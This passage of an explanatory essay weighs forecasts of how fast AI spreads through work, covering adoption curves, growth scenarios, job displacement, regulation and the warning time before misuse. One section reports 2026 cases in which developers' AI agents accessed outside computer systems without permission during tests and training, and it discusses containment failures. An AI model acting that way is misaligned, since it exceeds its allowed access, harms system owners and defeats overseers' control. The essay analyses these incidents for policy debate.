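The starting range for redesigned work, about 2038 to 2052, already includes organisational delay. Licensing adds about a year to the central estimate. Work on insurance and power supply happens at the same time as redesign, so if both are ready by about 2036, the central estimate stays in the early 2040s.

Insurance and power would matter if organisations moved faster. If the employers of half of all employees were ready to depend on AI in 2031, many would still be waiting for one or the other. That is a reason to keep the early end of the range at about 2035, though it isn't a hard limit, because some employers would go ahead uninsured or generate their own electricity. The combined estimate is therefore 2035 to 2052, with the early 2040s most likely.

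These delays hardly change the estimate of when half of workers will use AI weekly. That estimate is still mid-2027 to 2033, and at the recent pace, workers would reach that level in early 2028.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A single date hides how unevenly AI is likely to spread. To show the unevenness, a forecaster can give each kind of work its own S-shaped, or logistic, curve. On such a curve the odds of adoption, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't, grow by the same factor every year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, so they have to grow ninefold to reach half and ninefold again to reach 90%. If half-adoption takes four years, 90% takes eight. As a formula,

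adoption after t years = 1 / (1 + 9^(1 − t/h))

where h is the number of years to half-adoption.

The example uses only invented inputs. It splits all work into three groups, each starting at 10% adoption at the end of 2026. Adoption here means the share of a group's work routinely done with AI, so it doesn't exactly match either milestone.

| Kind of work | Share of all work | Years to half-adoption (fast / slow) | Adoption after five years (fast / slow) |
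|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated digital tasks | 30% | 2 / 6 | 96% / 41% |
| Work that needs process redesign | 45% | 4 / 15 | 63% / 19% |
| Licensed or approved work | 25% | 7 / 25 | 35% / 15% |
| All work | 100% | – | 66% / 24% |

The bottom row is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of work. In the fast case, that is 0.30 × 96% + 0.45 × 63% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 66%.

The next table starts from the fast case and slows one group at a time.

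| Assumptions | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All groups fast | 66% | 91% |
| Only digital tasks slow | 50% | 86% |
| Only work that needs redesign slow | 46% | 63% |
| Only licensed work slow | 61% | 79% |
| All groups slow | 24% | 44% |

Changing the middle group's half-adoption time from 4 to 15 years lowers the five-year figure from 66% to 46%. No other single change has as large an effect, and this effect grows over time. The adoption speed for digital tasks matters nearly as much at first, but even under the slow assumption, AI is used for most of them within ten years.

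The result depends partly on the size of the groups. A quarter of all work is a high figure for the licensed group, since licensing and vehicle rules probably affect only about a tenth. If the other 15 percentage points moved to the middle group, slowing that group would matter even more, lowering five-year adoption from 70% to 44%.

### Where to look for evidence

The most useful evidence would come from work such as claims handling, payroll and purchasing, where workers don't need a licence but employers have to change how the work is done. Most of the good studies so far are about programmers, and we would learn little about these other jobs from another. A careful study of how long insurers take to go from buying AI agents to depending on them could change the forecast a lot.

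Even a rough survey will soon show whether AI is spreading quickly or slowly through digital tasks, because adoption there would reach 50% by the end of 2028 in the fast case and 19% in the slow one. In the middle group, the figures would be 25% and 13%. A survey that counted light use as adoption could easily miss that difference, so researchers need to ask employers what they have reorganised and when they began.

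### Growth forecasts that expect long lags

Several published forecasts make very different assumptions about diffusion, and their outcomes aren't yet known. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026 that asked how capable AI would be by 2030 and, separately, how it would affect the American economy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public.

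The survey described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true.

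| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues didn't specify a rate of diffusion. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay its use. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The survey therefore removed cost and unreliability, two of the usual reasons for delay, and left mostly organisations, rules and supply. When economists explained why they expected only modest growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples.

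A lag as long as the computer's can't fully explain the economists' forecasts, though. American productivity growth picked up about 16 years after the IBM PC came out. In the rapid scenario the abilities exist by 2030, so the same lag would end in 2046. Yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. Economists must expect a longer lag, a smaller effect once AI has spread, or strong forces in the other direction, such as an ageing population. They are also less sure than the median suggests. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the same scenario and period, the result was about a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

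Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expect different rates of AI progress. This partly supports studying diffusion separately from capability, but "effects" also includes what happens after AI has spread. The low response rate is another weakness. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

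Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are far more optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. Even so, they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. This baseline exceeds the median economist's growth forecast for rapid AI progress in Karger and colleagues' survey. Moll and Imas point out that growth of 4.7% a year would make a country twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as rich.

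In their view, double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The first condition is about diffusion. The others could fail even if AI spread quickly, so slow growth in 2035 wouldn't prove that diffusion had been slow. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. But the conditions are probably linked, because AI that could automate research would also be better at automating other work. That would make the chance of all five holding higher.

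Moll and Imas say they aren't making a forecast, but they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth reached 10%, so winning wouldn't show that they were right about 10% growth.

### Scenarios that state a rate of diffusion

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes the diffusion assumption explicit. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, such as reviewing contracts, by how often people or firms use AI for those tasks, such as the share of contract reviews done with it. Both shares follow logistic curves. The last row of the table comes from the diffusion curves.

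| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Years from mid-2026 until half of affected work uses AI | – | 9.5 | 4.3 | 3 |

Diffusion makes a large difference. If AI had the abilities of the extreme scenario but diffused only as much as in the modest scenario, it would do 10% of all work in 2030 instead of 30%. That is less than in the substantial scenario, where AI is much less capable.

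Korinek and colleagues estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: labour's 60% share of income, the share of tasks AI affects, the share of that work done with AI, and the gain each time somebody uses it. For the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The gain of 0.45 is a logarithm and means roughly 57% more output for the same cost. The same calculation gives 14% for the extreme scenario, or about 5% if abilities and gains are extreme but diffusion is modest. This method is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large changes.

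The scenarios have no probabilities, and they don't cover the slow view well. Even in the modest scenario, half of affected work uses AI by about the end of 2035. In the slow case of the worked example, work that needs redesign doesn't reach that level until 2041. Each scenario also uses a single diffusion curve for all affected tasks, so a hospital and a software company adopt AI at the same rate.

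Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected that in 2030 people would use AI for 40% of the work it could do, the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of answers ran from 22% to 61%, a range about as wide as that of the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic sells AI, but it has published the model's inputs, so readers can replace any that they think make AI spread too fast.

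In another model, described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. The date of such growth then depends on how soon AI can do that much work and how soon employers let it.

### The gap between capability and full automation

The AI researchers' median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes the time employers need to put the machines to use. If so, the 69-year gap looks like a forecast of extremely slow diffusion.

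A 69-year timeline for near-complete automation looks less extreme if adoption follows a logistic curve. Starting from 10%, reaching 99% takes about three times as long as reaching 50%. Half-adoption would therefore take about 22 years, slightly less than the slow assumption for licensed work.

However, the gap is weak evidence about diffusion. It measures an adoption lag only if respondents imagined the same machines in both questions and understood the second to be about use. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The difference between two medians also may not match the delay a typical respondent expects.

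Other summaries of the debate combine capability and diffusion in a single date. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) puts Amodei and Korinek in a camp that expects AI to do many work tasks reliably within 5 to 10 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor in one that expects it to take longer. If that date passes without much change, readers won't be able to tell from the forecast alone whether AI capabilities developed more slowly than expected or employers adopted them more slowly.

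### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count organisational delay twice. The starting range already includes reorganisation, so adding another three to seven years for it would give 2041 to 2059. Forecasters can make the same mistake with the productivity J-curve, which belongs only in forecasts of measured growth, not adoption.

A forecast that treats access to AI as use will predict adoption that is too fast. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10% in mid-2026, well below the share of firms that use AI, because those firms use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. In the worked example, the middle group starts at 10% and reaches 63% after five years if its odds grow at the fast rate. If it started at 41%, the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, it would reach 92% at the same rate.

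Applying one rate to all sectors can produce a wrong forecast even with perfect data. In the fast case, adoption across all work rises from 10% to 31% in the first two years. A single logistic curve through those two points predicts 78% after five years, but the actual figure in the example is 66%. The curve predicts too much because digital tasks provide most of the early growth, and once nearly all of them use AI, further growth has to come from the slower groups.

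## Work out what the speed means for adaptation and warning

If redesigned work reaches half of American employees in the early 2040s, people have about 15 years to adjust. A payroll clerk can use that time to plan a career. That time is much less useful to an engineer who protects a power grid, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available. Adoption forecasts are therefore more useful for planning changes to jobs than for judging how much warning people will get of dangerous uses.

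### Job losses and normal departures

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, AI removes 40% of the jobs in equal yearly steps, and 3% of workers leave each year anyway. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire in a typical year, and the other 0.5% change careers. These numbers are invented, and real exit rates vary a lot between occupations.

| | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
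| Jobs removed | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Workers who leave anyway | 12,600 | 60,600 |
| Workers laid off | 27,400 | 0 |
| New workers hired | 0 | 20,600 |

In the five-year case, employers cut 8,000 jobs a year while only 2,000 to 3,000 people leave, so they have to make most of the remaining cuts through layoffs. In the 25-year case, they cut 1,600 jobs a year, which is always fewer than the number of people who leave. Young people who would have joined the occupation lose out instead. Without AI, employers would have hired 75,000 of them over the 25 years.

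If 6% of workers left the occupation each year instead of 3%, layoffs over five years would fall to 14,800. But people can change careers only if other occupations are hiring, and AI may be shrinking those too.

Employment in British farming and mining declined slowly over about a century. Sarah O'Connor writes in Gestión that the two employed more than 14% of the population in 1920 and almost 1% in 2016. Their share fell by just under 3% a year on average. In many declining trades, older workers retired and young people went elsewhere. But some episodes were very fast, such as the closure of most British coal mines in the decade after 1984.

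If 3% of workers leave an occupation each year, employers could cut about 32% of its jobs over 15 years without laying anyone off. If they had only until 2035, the early end of the range for redesigned work, they could cut about 22%. Redesign doesn't have to reduce employment, though. Its pace could also vary by occupation, with claims handling changing in five years while nursing barely changes in 15.

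### When retraining can't keep up

Two economies can reach the same level of automation and still treat their workers very differently on the way, according to Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*. Levy Yeyati, an economist in Buenos Aires, models the number of workers displaced each year as

Φ = Sκa(1 − a)

If automation eventually displaces a share S of workers and κ is the speed of adoption, the rate of displacement peaks at Sκ/4, when half of those workers have been displaced. Doubling the speed doubles the peak rate but doesn't change the total. If S is 40% and displacement takes five years to go from 10% to 90% complete, the peak is about 8.8% of workers a year. If it takes 25 years, the peak is about 1.8%.

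Displaced workers then wait to retrain. Some succeed, while others give up and leave the labour force for good. In the model, people are more likely to give up when retraining is crowded or when wages in the remaining jobs fall. Employers ignore the crowding they cause, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. Better retraining raises the speed that is best, so Levy Yeyati recommends investing in retraining and then letting adoption accelerate, rather than simply slowing it.

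Levy Yeyati's equations support the claim about peak unemployment better than the claim that fast adoption makes more people give up permanently. The number who retrain each year is ρU, where U is the number waiting and ρ is a fixed rate. Retraining therefore grows in proportion to the number waiting, which real colleges would struggle to manage. In the simplest version, crowding makes mΦ/ρ people give up each year, where m measures how strongly crowding discourages them. The total over the whole transition is mS/ρ at any speed. The wage effect also depends on how many people retrain, regardless of when. Speed therefore doesn't change the total number who give up, only the timing, except where the model has to stop the exit rate from falling below zero. Levy Yeyati also describes a curved exit rate, which could restore the result that faster adoption makes more people give up.

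A fixed number of training places would restore it more directly. If colleges could retrain 3,000 people a year, they would have retrained 15,000 of the 27,400 laid-off workers after five years. The other 12,400 would still be waiting, some for another four years, and many might give up.

Levy Yeyati uses the example of Ford's Highland Park factory, which introduced the moving assembly line in 1913–14. Output per worker tripled within 18 months, annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled wages to $5 a day. Turnover that high suggests that workers were quitting the new jobs, so it is poor evidence that machines displaced people faster than Detroit could re-employ them.

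How quickly workers can retrain also depends on how closely the new work resembles the old. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) explain that craftsmen in the early 1900s could adapt their manual skills to industrial machinery, so experienced workers moved fairly quickly. When new jobs need more specialised skills, experienced workers struggle to switch even for higher pay, and the jobs are filled mainly by young people who train for them. A claims handler could probably learn to review an AI's decisions in weeks, but would need years to become an electrician.

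### Import competition from China

The "China shock", which the MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues studied, is the best-known recent case of an economy changing faster than workers could adjust. In Levy Yeyati's summary, American areas exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs and wages for more than a decade, and many people left the labour force permanently. O'Connor adds that many of the affected textile workers lived in the same places and couldn't move quickly enough.

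Autor and his co-authors estimated that the United States lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to import competition between 1999 and 2011. That is less than 0.2% of American jobs a year, far below the 3% exit rate in the example. But a national comparison with normal departures can look reassuring while particular towns do very badly. If a factory that employs a tenth of a town closes in one year, retirements in other towns don't help the workers who lost their jobs.

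Central Banking reports that economists at the Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 warned that white-collar workers might face a shock like the China shock. Office workers are less geographically concentrated than textile workers were, and many live in cities with other employers. But AI could reduce hiring at most of those employers at once, whereas laid-off textile workers who managed to move could find jobs in industries that didn't compete with China.

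### How fast lawmakers move

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act's main duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. At that pace, a law proposed in 2027 could take effect before 2035. But weekly use of AI will probably reach half of American workers before a law proposed today takes effect.

Legislators already have laws to build on. The Knight Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" notes that most high-risk sectors have rules that apply with or without AI. American states also considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Some laws speed up adoption. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce, and clear federal rules in 2016 led to rapid growth in the use of small drones.

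Voters may not wait for the gradual approach to work. In a poll that O'Connor cites, 60% of registered American voters thought the use of AI was advancing too fast and 6% thought it was advancing too slowly. A few years of visible layoffs could lead to much blunter measures than a retraining programme.

Governments can still wait to see how AI affects jobs before they respond. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing workforce policy on observed effects such as displacement, but basing safety measures on what AI systems can do. This makes sense because a government can expand unemployment benefits after the first layoffs, but it can't undo a successful attack on a water supply.

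### Why slow adoption might give warning

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They conclude that society has many chances to intervene and doesn't need to "fret as much" about how fast capabilities improve.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The argument is good for accidents in a hospital or a bank, where managers have to buy a system, test it and gradually give it more responsibility. Each step gives them a chance to notice a fault.

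Misuse follows a different path. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a chain from a capability to its harmful effects. Their second step, "diffusion", means that the capability becomes available to users, which is closer to deployment. The table follows their example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a weapons company's staff.

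| Step | What happens | How society can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes well | Train it to refuse harmful requests |
| Availability | The criminal gets access | Release it in stages, or ban abusive customers |
| Use | The criminal sends fake emails | Avoid: make staff contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An employee gives away a password | Defend: train staff and limit who can open sensitive files |
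| Impact | A foreign state buys the stolen designs | Remedy: plant misleading documents among the real ones |

The last three rows are adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. Adaptation becomes more important as models get cheaper, because governments can't supervise everyone who can build one. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

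None of the five steps requires an ordinary employer to redesign its work, so forecasts of when employers will do that are a poor guide to when such attacks will start.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a better measure of warning time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability first appearing in the most advanced models and appearing in models anyone can get. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

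The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so a government could track the few companies that can afford it. But any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, soon gets cheaper to achieve. Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. She thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

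The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough measure of the buffer, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once its parameters are public. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. It had earlier estimated three months.

Four months may be too short. The top score rose 17 points in the 13 months to September 2026, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about six months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. For cyber capabilities, which matter more here than a general score, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the buffer, though someone with only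 a laptop would have to wait longer.

Defenders need to compare the buffer with how long their work takes:

unprotected time = R − (F + B)

R is the time needed to build a defence, F is how far ahead people foresee the capability, and B is the buffer. If hospitals need 24 months to secure their systems and nobody starts until a frontier model shows the ability, a six-month buffer leaves them exposed for 18 months. If good tests gave them a year's warning and developers delayed open releases by another six months, the hospitals would be ready on time.

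Toner recommends both ways of lengthening the buffer. She also suggests using it for measures such as helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She warns that the approach could fail if several threats arrive within a few years, and that it doesn't address AI systems escaping human control.

### Attackers can skip the slow steps

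Criminals can adopt AI without a purchasing committee, a licence or an insurer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that software for finding security flaws has long outperformed people and has been free to everyone, yet defenders gained a lot from it. Defenders can examine their own systems more closely than an outsider can.

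Attackers also still face practical limits. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and skills that can't be fully learned from a manual, and governments can restrict some of these without regulating AI.

Defenders have to adopt AI too, which weakens this reply because many of them are organisations that the rest of the forecast describes as slow adopters. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk. If a hospital takes five years to install better defences while criminals use a new model within weeks, its slow adoption shortens its effective warning time. They also acknowledge that early internet worms briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

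### Developers use their strongest models first

AI companies can use a model for months before they sell it, so it can cause harm before anyone in the wider economy has adopted it. They also have strong reasons to give their agents a lot of freedom, since they want AI to do more of their research.

In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. The slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals could not have given the owners of those systems any warning. Outsiders could learn of these incidents only by detecting them or waiting for the developers to disclose them.

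The best reply from supporters of the slow view is that running an agent that can reach outside systems is already a kind of deployment, even if no customer uses it. The company should therefore apply the usual controls, such as giving the agent access only to what its task requires, and the owners of outside systems should have defences that work against any intruder. The incidents partly support this reply, because better containment would probably have prevented them. They also led to scrutiny of the companies before anything worse happened.

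But they count against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that controlling AI without first aligning it with human intentions doesn't seem "particularly hard", but some of the most expert organisations in the world failed at it. The paperclip example also assumes that an organisation gives a system more access only after it has behaved well. A company competing to release the next model may not be that patient, and perhaps nobody outside the company can check.

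### Blocked adoption can catch up suddenly

Slow adoption can also lead to faster change later. Suppose AI becomes able to take over another 5% of an occupation's work each year, but a rule prevents employers from using it for six years. If they then catch up over the next two years, 40% of the work shifts to AI at 20% a year. Without the rule, the same 40% would have shifted over eight years at 5% a year. Workers would have had more time to adjust, and employers would have found the system's faults while it was doing less of the work.

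A sudden catch-up is plausible, but two years is close to the fastest case. Employers would still need to redesign their work, which takes a large organisation perhaps three to seven years, and American states rarely change their rules together. Even the rapid electrification of factories in the 1920s took the whole decade. A sudden catch-up is more likely where one decision removes most of the barrier, for example when a national insurer agrees to pay for AI that hospitals have already installed.

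### Resilience or a slower frontier

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means being able to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who adopt AI. They also recommend speeding up useful adoption by paying for training, publishing government data and improving the electricity grid.

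Most of these measures would help on either view of AI. The exception is making powerful models widely available, including through open releases. Narayanan and Kapoor think this prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restricting what companies release as a way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They argue that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread by a few months at most, and that governments would need increasingly severe powers to delay it longer. They compare this with the American government's eventually abandoned attempt to restrict encryption software, which online banking now depends on. But a few months could double a buffer of four to eight months, so modest delays are more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, provided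 defenders use the time.

Resilience is also slow to build, because it needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe the federal government as bad at. Researchers at RAND suggest that countries that manage AI risks well will keep more of AI's benefits, which gives governments a selfish reason to improve. But governments have had the same reason to prepare for pandemics, and they still underinvest in doing so.

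The alternative is to slow frontier AI development. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to help them pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The same month, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

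Slowing AI development could lengthen the buffer. If every developer moved at half speed, an 8-point gap would last about a year instead of six months, and each new danger would also arrive later. But if only the leading companies slowed down, their open-weight rivals would catch up and the buffer would shrink. A slowdown meant to limit misuse therefore needs wide agreement, which is difficult to reach and even more difficult to enforce.

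The case for pacing is stronger for accidents inside AI companies, because hospitals and grid operators can't supervise a laboratory's experiments. Independent evaluators could provide some of that supervision, even if only one company accepted them. Pacing frontier development is poorly suited to limiting job losses, because employers could spend years adopting models that already exist. Retraining and unemployment benefits would help displaced workers more directly.

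### What both sides agreed on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors that the researcher Nicholas Carlini organised. They agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

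They still disagreed about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

On policy, the five agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it. They also agreed that:

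- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned;
- today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and AI companies themselves;
- developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models during and after training;
- rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

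The last three points apply directly to what AI companies do with their own models before release. Agreement on them means more than agreement in most joint statements because the signatories expect such different futures. Asterisk published the statement before the 2026 incidents, so the signatories weren't reacting to them.

Agreement hasn't led to much action. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.
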